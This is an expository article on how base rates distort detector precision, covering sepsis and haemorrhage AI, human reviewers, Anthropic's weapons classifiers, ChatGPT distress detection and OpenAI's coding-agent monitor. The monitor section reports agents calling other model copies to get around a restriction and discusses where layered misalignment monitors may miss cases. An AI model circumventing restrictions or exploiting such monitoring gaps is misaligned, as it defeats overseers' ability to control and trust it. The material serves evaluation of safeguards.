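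*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gives a recall of 33%, an FPR of 17% and a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Patients with sepsis were only about twice as likely to set off an alert as patients without it.

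Rarity alone does not explain this result, because a change in prevalence alone leaves AUROC unchanged, and Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was labeled. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal one and dropped scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

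A detector of users in crisis could get similarly inflated results if its test conversations included the messages after someone gave the user a helpline number.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the time window affects measured performance. In two county emergency departments, 2,253 (31%) of the 7,183 visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point. Within a six-hour window for sepsis, precision was 7.6% and recall was 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

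Epic released a second version in 2022, built on a different kind of model that each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each system, they chose the threshold that gave 60% recall.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | FPR | Precision |
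|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but at least three-quarters of its alerts were false. Precision also did not follow prevalence. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's precision was higher because its FPR was about a quarter as high. The threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had a very different recall.

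These figures count whole visits, but staff see individual alerts, and one visit can produce many. When Wong, Currey and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each score above the threshold, precision was 3% to 5%, so staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model without local tuning. Precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per score, or 24 false alerts for each true one. AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per score.

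Part of the difference comes from how testers usually score a stay. For a patient with sepsis, they take the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. A test that scores long harmful agent runs against short harmless ones would have the same flaw.

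Alerts from a live system can change the labels used to measure its performance. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no change in the recorded sepsis rate after the switch, though the older model had already been sending alerts. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because no clinician in their hospitals saw the scores.

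### Brain scans and rare diseases

Evaluations of AI that detects brain haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) show the effect of prevalence more clearly. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten studies and found a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%. It then recalculated each detector's precision for a prevalence of 10%, roughly the share of out-of-hours head scans in Britain that show a haemorrhage.

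| Detector | Prevalence in the test | Measured precision | Precision recalculated for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai | 42% | 85% | 47% |
| Winner of a 2019 haemorrhage contest | 42% | 93% | 65% |
| Aidoc, largest hospital test | 20% | 85% | 71% |
| Aidoc, second test | 19% | 74% | 63% |
| Aidoc, smallest test | 10% | 61% | 62% |

The top two rows come from a public set of 491 scans with an unusually high share of haemorrhages. The Aidoc rows come from a commercial product running in hospitals, and they support the formula. Measured precision differed by 24 percentage points between the three tests but by 9 points after the recalculation, so most of the difference came from prevalence. Recall (84% to 89%) and the FPR (4% to 6%) stayed fairly steady.

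Another study in the review shows the same detector at two very different base rates. The researchers ran it on 5,965 scans, 11% of which had a haemorrhage, and 66% of the scans it flagged had one. They also considered using it to catch haemorrhages that radiologists had missed. Only the 313 flagged scans that a radiologist had called clear would then need a second look, and 2 of them contained one. Precision in that role was 0.6%, because the radiologists had already found nearly all the haemorrhages.

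Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) covered 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. For the best-performing systems, they calculated a precision of 49.6% in emergency departments where haemorrhage is uncommon and 89.1% among high-risk trauma patients, more than a third of whom have a haemorrhage. Both figures again come from the formula, using the same error rates for both groups.

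They also compared benchmark results with results in clinical use. Among commercial systems, recall was 0.077 lower in the clinic and specificity was 0.032 lower. Alhasan and colleagues stress the loss of recall and describe specificity as relatively well preserved, but specificity matters more for precision. Their percentages imply that recall fell from about 95% to 87% and that the FPR roughly doubled, from about 3% to 6%. If 10% of scans showed haemorrhage, precision would drop from 78% to 61%, and the loss of recall would account for less than 2 of those 17 points. The two sets of results come from different studies, not from the same systems tested in both settings, so differences between the systems may explain some of the gap.

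Rare diseases have base rates similar to those of rare harms online. Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, tested 42 algorithms that search British family doctors' records for 34 rare diseases. Many of the researchers work for Mendelian, which makes the tool. The median algorithm flagged 34 in a million people without the disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by a median of 1,167, compared with 45 for the example detector. Even so, the median precision, adjusted for how common each disease is, was 3.1%, and the median recall was 3.8%.

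The adjusted precision also depends on the prevalence estimate used. With the same error rates, the algorithm for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, has a precision of 42% at the prevalence from published research and 11% at the prevalence of diagnoses in the records. The true prevalence is uncertain because doctors miss many cases, which is the reason for building the tool.

### When recall and the false-positive rate move

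Apart from the three Aidoc tests, most of these hospital figures are hard to reconcile with the prior-shift assumption that each class looks the same everywhere. The age groups in the Boston study show this clearly. Tuttle and colleagues used one model and one threshold in one hospital network.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
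| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, which would make precision far higher in the oldest group if error rates were constant. Precision is lower in the oldest group because the model flags a third of its patients who do not have sepsis. These patients are probably sicker in other ways, and the model may be picking up those illnesses. The youngest group has only 54 sepsis cases, so its recall is uncertain, but the fortyfold difference in FPR between the groups is too large to be chance.

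Suppose someone had measured recall and the FPR in one of these populations and used the formula to predict precision in another:

| Rates measured in | Applied to | Predicted precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MetroHealth | 6% | 20% |
| MetroHealth | Michigan | 39% | 13% |
| Boston, over 69 | Boston, under 34 | 1.4% | 22.9% |
| Boston, under 34 | Boston, over 69 | 77% | 13.7% |

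The predictions are wrong by a factor of three to sixteen. In all four rows, carrying the old precision over unchanged would have been more accurate, even though doing so failed badly on the market data. Both methods assume that something stays constant, and in the sepsis data the drop in the FPR happened to offset the drop in prevalence.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. People with a disease range from mildly to severely ill, and people without it range from healthy to nearly ill, so a test's error rates depend on where in these ranges the people tested fall. Many conditions are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. In a population with a higher average, more people are ill, and they tend to be further above the cut-off, where a test detects them easily. A larger share of the people without the condition are also just below the cut-off, where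 a test tends to flag them by mistake. As prevalence rises, recall therefore rises and specificity falls.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for heart disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, 65% of positive results would be correct in the first group and 30% in the second.

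Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Chance alone would produce about two such results. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. In a larger collection of studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that, as expected, higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

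If harm detectors followed the same pattern, an enriched test set would overstate both recall and the FPR, and the formula would then underestimate precision in deployment. There are two reasons not to count on this. First, Leeflang and colleagues' trend cannot extend to such large changes in prevalence. Going from 50% to 0.1% prevalence would add 5 to 25 points of specificity, but a detector with 98% specificity can gain only 2. Second, a clinic's patients arrive with a natural mix of mild and severe cases, whereas a tester picks the harmful and harmless cases separately. A test set can pair blatant harm with trivially harmless chats, which makes both error rates look lower than they will be in use.

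Clear-cut test sets are common in medicine too. Agarwal and colleagues required every test set to include normal scans, scans with the target condition and scans with some other abnormality. They excluded 1,239 studies whose test sets did not represent clinical practice. They excluded almost all the studies of AI for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked blood vessel) because these compared stroke patients only with healthy people.

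In the rare-disease study, the cases are patients with a diagnosis in their records, and the algorithms searched the whole record. For Turner syndrome, another genetic disorder, most of the flags would have come after the diagnosis, when the record already contained the consequences of the diagnosis. An undiagnosed patient's record has fewer clues, so recall is probably lower than the measured figure among the undiagnosed patients the tool is meant to find.

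When a test set's harmful cases are easier to detect than those in deployment, the test mostly understates how much harm the detector misses and has less effect on precision. Suppose a detector catches 98% of blatant misuse and 40% of subtle misuse. A test set assembled from user complaints might be 80% blatant, which gives a recall of 86%. If live misuse is only 30% blatant, recall in deployment is 57%. At an FPR of 2% and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, precision falls from 4.1% to 2.8%, which an operator might not notice among about 20,000 flags per million conversations. Missed cases rise from 136 to 426 per thousand harmful conversations, and reviewers never see them.

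### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

The people who review the flags have their own recall, which depends on prevalence even when the cases themselves do not change. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

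A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a change of threshold. The volunteers could still tell targets from clutter, but became more willing to answer that no target was there. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of retraining with many targets and immediate feedback helped them keep a sensible threshold afterwards. Junior doctors who read x-rays appear to adjust their threshold in a similar way after a run of normal or abnormal images.

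The base rate reviewers see is the precision of the detector that feeds their queue. For the example detector at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, that is 4.3%. The detector flags 900 of every 1,000 harmful conversations. If reviewers miss about a fifth of those, in line with the laboratory figures for that base rate, they find 720. Adding the second, independent detector from the earlier example between the first detector and the reviewers raises the queue's precision to 67% and passes on 810 harmful conversations. If reviewers miss 7% of those, they find 753, slightly more than with the first detector alone, even though the two detectors together have lower recall.

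This calculation assumes that reading a conversation is like glancing at a cluttered picture, which is doubtful because reviewers have more time and context than the volunteers had, and their decisions matter far more. The effect still seems likely to run in the same direction, since a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

The same bias affects measurement. If reviewers dismiss a fifth of the genuine cases among the flags, a true precision of 4.3% is measured as 3.4%. If they also overlook harm in a random sample of unflagged traffic, the estimated prevalence will be too low and the estimated recall too high. An operator can check for this by slipping known harmful conversations into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. These have to be about as subtle as the real ones, or the spectrum effect will distort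 the check too.

### What the algebra guarantees

Precision calculated from recall and the FPR is guaranteed to be correct only for the population in which those two rates were measured. Applying them to another population assumes that they stay about the same. That assumption held reasonably well for Aidoc's scans and the market detector but failed for sepsis.

How much a shift in recall or FPR matters depends on how much prevalence changes. Among the sepsis groups, prevalence varied at most tenfold, and the FPR shifted enough to cancel that out. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the example detector would need an FPR 999 times lower than on its balanced test set to keep its precision of 97.8% at the same recall. The largest FPR shift in the sepsis data was fortyfold, and recall fell by almost half along with it.

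If the example detector's FPR fell fortyfold, from 2% to 0.05%, with no loss of recall, its precision at 1 in 1,000 would be 64%, so most of what it flagged would be real harm. If the FPR doubled, as it seems to have done for commercial haemorrhage detectors, precision would be 2.2%, and almost everything flagged would be a false alarm. The unadjusted 97.8% is too high in both cases. Finding out which case applies requires running the detector on live traffic and labelling a sample of what it flags.

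## False alarms from harm detectors on live AI traffic

Labelling live traffic takes time, but even before anyone reads the flagged items, their number alone sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

### What a count of flags shows

The alert rate has one part from harmful cases and one from harmless cases:

alert rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

The harmless part cannot be larger than the whole, so

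FPR ≤ alert rate / (1 − π).

When harm is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the ceiling on the false positive rate is almost equal to the alert rate. A detector that flags 0.05% of live traffic flags at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. The operator can conclude this without labeling any traffic, and needs to know only that harm is rare, not the exact rate. Supporting the same claim on a test set with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 harmless cases that resemble live traffic, with no false alarms among them.

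The alert rate shows almost nothing about recall. Suppose a million queries include 100 harmful ones and the detector flags 500 queries in all:

| Harmful queries caught | Recall | False alarms | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 0.050% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 450 | 0.045% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 400 | 0.040% | 20% |

The operator sees 500 flags in every row. A program that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would produce the same count.

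With a rough idea of π, the operator can also put a ceiling on precision. Correct flags cannot outnumber harmful cases, so

precision ≤ π / alert rate.

If a detector flags 500 queries per million, its precision is at most 20% when 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, and at most 2% when 1 in 100,000 is.

### Refused requests at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the share of traffic refused by the classifiers that guard its chatbot, Claude, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers block exchanges without waiting for human review, so when there is a false alarm, someone with a harmless request gets no answer.

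Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a prototype harm detector largely on text that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They set its thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If 1 conversation in 10,000 was a real attempt to get weapons information, at most 1 refusal in 4,400 was correct. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

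The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations that the team drew at random from free and paying users. With so few refusals, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The figure counts only the answers that the classifiers took away, which makes it a sensible measure for users. It is not a strict upper bound on the classifiers' FPR, because it leaves out harmless requests that they flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

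In automated tests, the same system blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds absent from its training data. Precision equals π·TPR divided by the alert rate, so with 95% as recall and 0.38% as the alert rate, precision would be about 25% if 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack and 2.5% if 1 in 10,000 were. Recall is the less certain input, because the test attacks all concerned ten chosen questions, and real attackers may ask and try other things.

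Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the successor system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores real queries without affecting users. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. Its first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received.

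Cunningham and colleagues present the 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%. The two figures are hard to compare because 0.05% is a share of queries and 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, and because the systems guarded different models against different lists of topics. The paper also makes a closer comparison of four designs, all measured on production traffic. The last column is calculated from the ceiling above.

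| Design | Production queries refused | Highest possible precision if 1 query in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (the 2025 design) | 0.073% | 14% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 26% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 0.050% | 20% |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the 2025 design, not seven or eight times fewer, and it refuses more than the two designs in between. However, it takes far less compute to run and resisted attacks best. The probe may explain some of the extra refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The designs also guarded different Claude models, which could account for part of the difference.

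The table can also be used to check how well public test data predicts false alarms in production. The team set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both false-alarm rates were lower than on WildChat, but the first was almost twice the second.

### Averages that hide who gets refused

The choice of harmless text matters even more when a detector covers a technical subject. Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their improved classifiers so that the system would refuse at most 0.5% more of WildChat's longer conversations than Claude alone did, at most 5% of its single-question ones, and at most 5% more of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The 0.38-point increase in refusals on live traffic is close to the 0.5% limit and far below the two 5% limits.

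Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A low average FPR can hide a high FPR for one group. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations concern chemistry, and the classifiers refuse 10% of those and 0.18% of everything else. The overall FPR is then about 0.38%, which looks acceptable, even though a chemistry student has one in ten harmless chemistry conversations refused. An operator can find such a group by calculating the alert rate for each topic. The ceiling on FPR also holds within a topic, as long as harm is rare there.

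Longer answers also give the classifiers more chances to raise a false alarm, because the classifiers score an answer while Claude is still writing it and cut it off as soon as the score passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on an average over 16 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a similar running average in operation. Without it, one odd word could have stopped a harmless answer.

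A shadow deployment also doesn't show how people react to refusals. Someone whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it and be refused again, or may give up and never send their later questions. The live refusal rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.05%, even if the traffic is otherwise the same.

The first tier of OpenAI's biology safeguard is a fast classifier that detects whether content is related to biology at all, according to a company passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. More computationally intensive checks follow only where needed. The first tier is therefore correct to flag a student's question about cell division, which becomes a false alarm only if a later check flags it as misuse. Recall or precision for the first tier would measure how well it recognizes biology, not how well it detects misuse.

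Readers need the second tier's FPR on harmless biology messages, and the share of traffic that reaches that tier, to estimate how often the whole system wrongly flags harmless messages. If 2% of messages concern biology and the second tier wrongly flags 1% of those, the combined FPR is 0.02%. If 1 message in 100,000 is dangerous and overall recall is 90%, a million messages would produce 9 correct flags and 200 false ones, a precision of 4.3%. A test set of ordinary chats would probably make the second tier look much better, because few of them resemble laboratory work.

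### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT show how low the FPR has to be for a detector meant to find users in crisis. In a footnote on the tradeoff between precision and recall, the company compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The third column below gives the highest FPR at which half of the flags would be correct, if the detector catches 80% of the relevant messages.

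| Possible signs of | Share of messages | FPR needed for 50% precision | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.07% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.024% | 0.15% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. In the last row, the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

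An FPR of 0.008% is one false alarm in 12,500 harmless messages. Confirming it on a test set would take about 37,500 harmless messages with no false alarms. Live traffic gives an easier but looser check. A detector that met the target for psychosis and mania would flag 0.016% of all messages, half of them correctly. The count alone would show only that the FPR was at most 0.016%, twice the true value.

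A detector that meets the target on messages can still flag mostly the wrong users. Suppose the average user sends 50 messages a week. By OpenAI's estimates, the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania would then each send about seven messages with such signs, so the correct flags fall on a few people. If the false alarms occur at random, they fall on different people, and about 0.4% of users would receive at least one in a week, nearly six times as many as the users who show signs. Half of the flagged messages would be flagged correctly, but only about 15% of the flagged users would show signs, even if the detector caught every user who did.

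The prevalence estimates have the same weakness, because finding such messages also depends on some kind of detector. OpenAI does not explain how it corrected its estimates for detection errors. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly, and that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

An estimate of prevalence based on a detector's flag rate can be very sensitive to the FPR. If a detector with 80% recall flagged 0.01% of messages and never raised a false alarm, the true prevalence would be 0.0125%. With an FPR of 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless messages, it would be 0.006%. With an FPR of 0.008%, it would be 0.0025%. The target FPR also depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.0025%, half of the flags would be correct only if the FPR were about 0.002%, a quarter of the figure in the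 table. An operator can avoid relying on an assumed FPR or prevalence by having people check a sample of the flags, though clinicians also disagree about difficult conversations.

OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic, and the same seems to be true of improvements. On the difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The estimated reduction in production traffic was 65%. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% on the difficult conversations and 80% in production, and for suicide and self-harm it was 61% and 65%. The production figures are estimates that depend on finding the relevant conversations.

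### Alerts about OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI also reported in a March 2026 post that the monitor for its internal coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of runs, raising about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million runs, the alert rate was at most about 0.01%, so the FPR for moderate alerts was also at most about 0.01%. That is hundreds of times lower than the rates of similar monitors on benchmarks. For example, the language-model judge in *StepShield* flagged 5.6% of harmless runs, which would have meant 560,000 alerts on 10 million harmless runs.

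The gap could exist partly because most coding work is routine, while benchmarks often include hard negatives. OpenAI's monitor may also be better than the benchmark judges. A moderate alert may require more serious behaviour than a benchmark's "rogue" label, in which case the comparison is between different tasks. The ceiling does not cover any lower-severity alerts, which could be far more numerous.

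The monitor found real problems, including agents that called other copies of a model to get around a restriction. But a count of 1,000 alerts doesn't show the monitor's precision, which could be 90% or 10%.

OpenAI said that it could not measure the false-negative rate, the share of bad runs that the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is some evidence of good recall, but the cases employees notice are probably among the easier ones to detect. Measuring recall properly would require reading runs that the monitor did not flag. If one in every 10,000 of those runs were bad, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 to find ten.

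The monitor raised no top-level alerts in 10 million runs, so its top-level alert rate is below about 0.3 per million runs, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to its top-level FPR without any further assumption, but the limit on the rate of severe misbehaviour depends on the monitor's recall. That limit is about 0.3 per million if the monitor catches every severe case, 3 per million if it catches one in ten, and 30 per million if it catches one in a hundred. Without a figure for recall, an operator cannot tell which of these limits applies.

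By late October 2026, OpenAI had built a system with more stages. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes, a model that reviews runs, an agent that investigates them and a further automated investigation, with people responding at the end. Each stage has its own alert rate, and staff only see what comes out of the last one. A low final count can mean that the early stages raise few false alarms or that the later stages remove many, and the later stages may also discard real cases. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which can show what the monitors miss if the audit includes runs that none of them flagged.

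### Who pays for a false alarm

Whether an FPR is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. When ChatGPT detects a sensitive conversation, OpenAI may pass it to a model that handles such conversations more safely, and it has expanded access to crisis hotlines. A user flagged by mistake gets a different model or a phone number they don't need. An operator could accept many such errors to catch more people at risk, so a precision of 5% might be reasonable.

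A wrong refusal harms the user more, because they lose an answer. But they can see the refusal, and can rephrase the question, complain or go to another service. The operator may learn from complaints which harmless topics its classifiers confuse with dangerous ones. Missed attacks produce no complaints, so an operator that relied on this feedback would learn much more about its false alarms than about its recall.

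Where people review the flags, false alarms take up staff time. OpenAI's staff can read 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, and the company says that more severe cases reach a person within 30 minutes. Reviewing flags from a consumer chatbot would be much harder. At the 50% precision calculated above for psychosis and mania, each billion messages would produce 160,000 flags. At five minutes per flag, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to review them. Half of that time would go into reading the private conversations of people who showed no such signs, and those people would lose privacy, though they may never learn of it.

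The worst false alarms lead the operator to close an account or to contact the police or a relative. The person may not know which message caused it and may have no chance to explain first. For these actions, precision has to be counted per person. In the ChatGPT example, if the operator acted on a single flagged message, about six of every seven people it reported would have shown no signs of psychosis or mania.

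An operator could instead report a user only after the detector has flagged them at least twice in a week. If false alarms were spread randomly across users, only about 8 harmless users in a million would be flagged twice, while nearly all users with seven relevant messages would be. About 99% of reports would be correct. But false alarms are probably concentrated among certain users. A novelist whose narrator hears voices, for example, may set off the detector every week. If the same number of false alarms came from just 0.1% of users, at four each, nearly all of these users would be flagged twice, and only about 41% of reports would be correct.

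## Reporting results for realistic base rates

An operator can forecast false alarms only if the detector's evaluators publish its recall, FPR and threshold, along with the make-up of the test set. Many evaluations omit some of these and instead report precision or F1 on an enriched set.

### What papers report now

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that none varied the share of attacks. Only four report a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Most of the others give results at one threshold, and one gives no numbers. The audit found studies through targeted searches, so it may have missed some.

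Readers can sometimes recalculate a published result for a realistic base rate. DriftNet, one of the audited detectors, has a published F1 of 0.983 on a test set in which 45% of sessions are attacks. If its precision and recall were both 98.3%, its FPR would be 1.4%. Its precision would then be 59% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 6.6% if 1 in 1,000 were.

Axelsson warned security researchers about base rates in 1999, and many of them think their field still gets this wrong. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. More than half at least partly used unsuitable performance measures, and the reviewers found a plain case of the base-rate fallacy in 10%. They also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 77% said the fallacy is frequent in security papers, and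 46% said it is easy to avoid. The 10% may look low next to these answers because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and because the survey asked about the whole field.

Arp and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for test sets with too many attacks. MCC measures how well flags and labels agree, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it also depends on prevalence. For the detector with 90% recall and a 2% FPR, MCC is 0.88 on the balanced test set and 0.19 when 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

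Malware research shows how much a test set's class mix can inflate a detector's reported score. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic test sets partly explained published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detectors of malicious Android apps. An extended version, also called *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), repeats the experiments on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Kan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malicious. They trained two detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on data with 90% malware and tested each on test sets with two different shares of malware.

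| Detector and test | F1 with 90% malware | F1 with 10% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, apps from all years mixed | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| DeepDrebin, apps from all years mixed | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Drebin, trained on 2014, tested on later years | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin, trained on 2014, tested on later years | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Recall barely changed with the share of malware in the test, so nearly all of the fall in F1 from left to right comes from lower precision. F1 also drops from the upper rows to the lower ones because malware changes over time, and training data drawn from every year includes relatives of the malware in the test.

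Together, the two scores in the third row imply a recall of about 68% and an FPR of about 20%. A reader could use those rates to calculate Drebin's precision for any share of malware, which isn't possible with either F1 score alone.

A realistic base rate can also be high. Kan and colleagues point out that most downloads of program files are malicious. A balanced test set would understate a detector's precision on these downloads.

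### Building a report for the example detector

The example detector flagged 450 of 500 harmful conversations and 10 of 500 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for testing agent detectors, and the ones about rare attacks and thresholds apply to harm detectors in general.

The report should start by stating what each class contains. For example, the harmful class might contain 300 blatant and 200 subtle conversations, and the harmless class 350 ordinary chats and 150 hard negatives. Readers need these numbers to judge how closely the test set resembles their own traffic. The report should also say whether a case is a message, a conversation or a whole agent run, where the cases came from and who labelled them.

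The report then gives the threshold and explains how the testers chose it. Arp and colleagues warn against choosing it using the test data. If the testers set it just above the highest score among the 500 harmless test conversations, the measured FPR will always be zero. But a new harmless conversation of the same kind would have a 1 in 501 chance of scoring higher than all 500, so the expected FPR is about 0.2%. If the detector catches 68% of harmful conversations at that threshold, precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would be about 25%, while the measured FPR would imply 100%.

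Choosing the threshold on separate data solves this problem only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Abbasi and colleagues' larger regression flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions from kinds of work missing from its training data, compared with 12% to 32% when they trained it on every kind. They therefore recommend reporting how a fixed threshold behaves on every test set.

With the threshold fixed, the testers can report recall and FPR, each with an interval and split by type of case. The false alarms below are invented, like the rest of the example.

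| Type of conversation | Cases | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all | 500 | 450 | 90% (recall) | 87% to 92% |
| Blatant | 300 | 291 | 97% | 94% to 99% |
| Subtle | 200 | 159 | 80% | 73% to 85% |
| Harmless, all | 500 | 10 | 2.0% (FPR) | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 350 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.6% |
| Hard negatives | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 2.8% to 11% |

Using the last two rows, an operator can recalculate the FPR for their own mix of harmless conversations. If hard negatives make up 5% of live harmless traffic instead of the test's 30%, the FPR falls from 2% to about 0.6%.

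The testers can calculate precision at several prevalences from recall and the overall FPR. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against a range of prevalences on a logarithmic axis, and call the plot a positive-prevalence precision curve. The curve is S-shaped and describes a detector at one threshold, whereas a precision-recall curve covers every threshold at one prevalence. For the example detector, precision reaches 50% at a prevalence of 1 in 46. Cutting the FPR tenfold lowers that prevalence to about 1 in 450. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 and AUPRC the same way.

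A few points on the curve also fit in a table, which completes the report:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per true alarm | Alerts per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 97.8% (96% to 99%) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 460 |
| 1 in 100 | 31% (19% to 49%) | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.1) | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% (2.3% to 8.8%) | 22 (10 to 42) | 21 |
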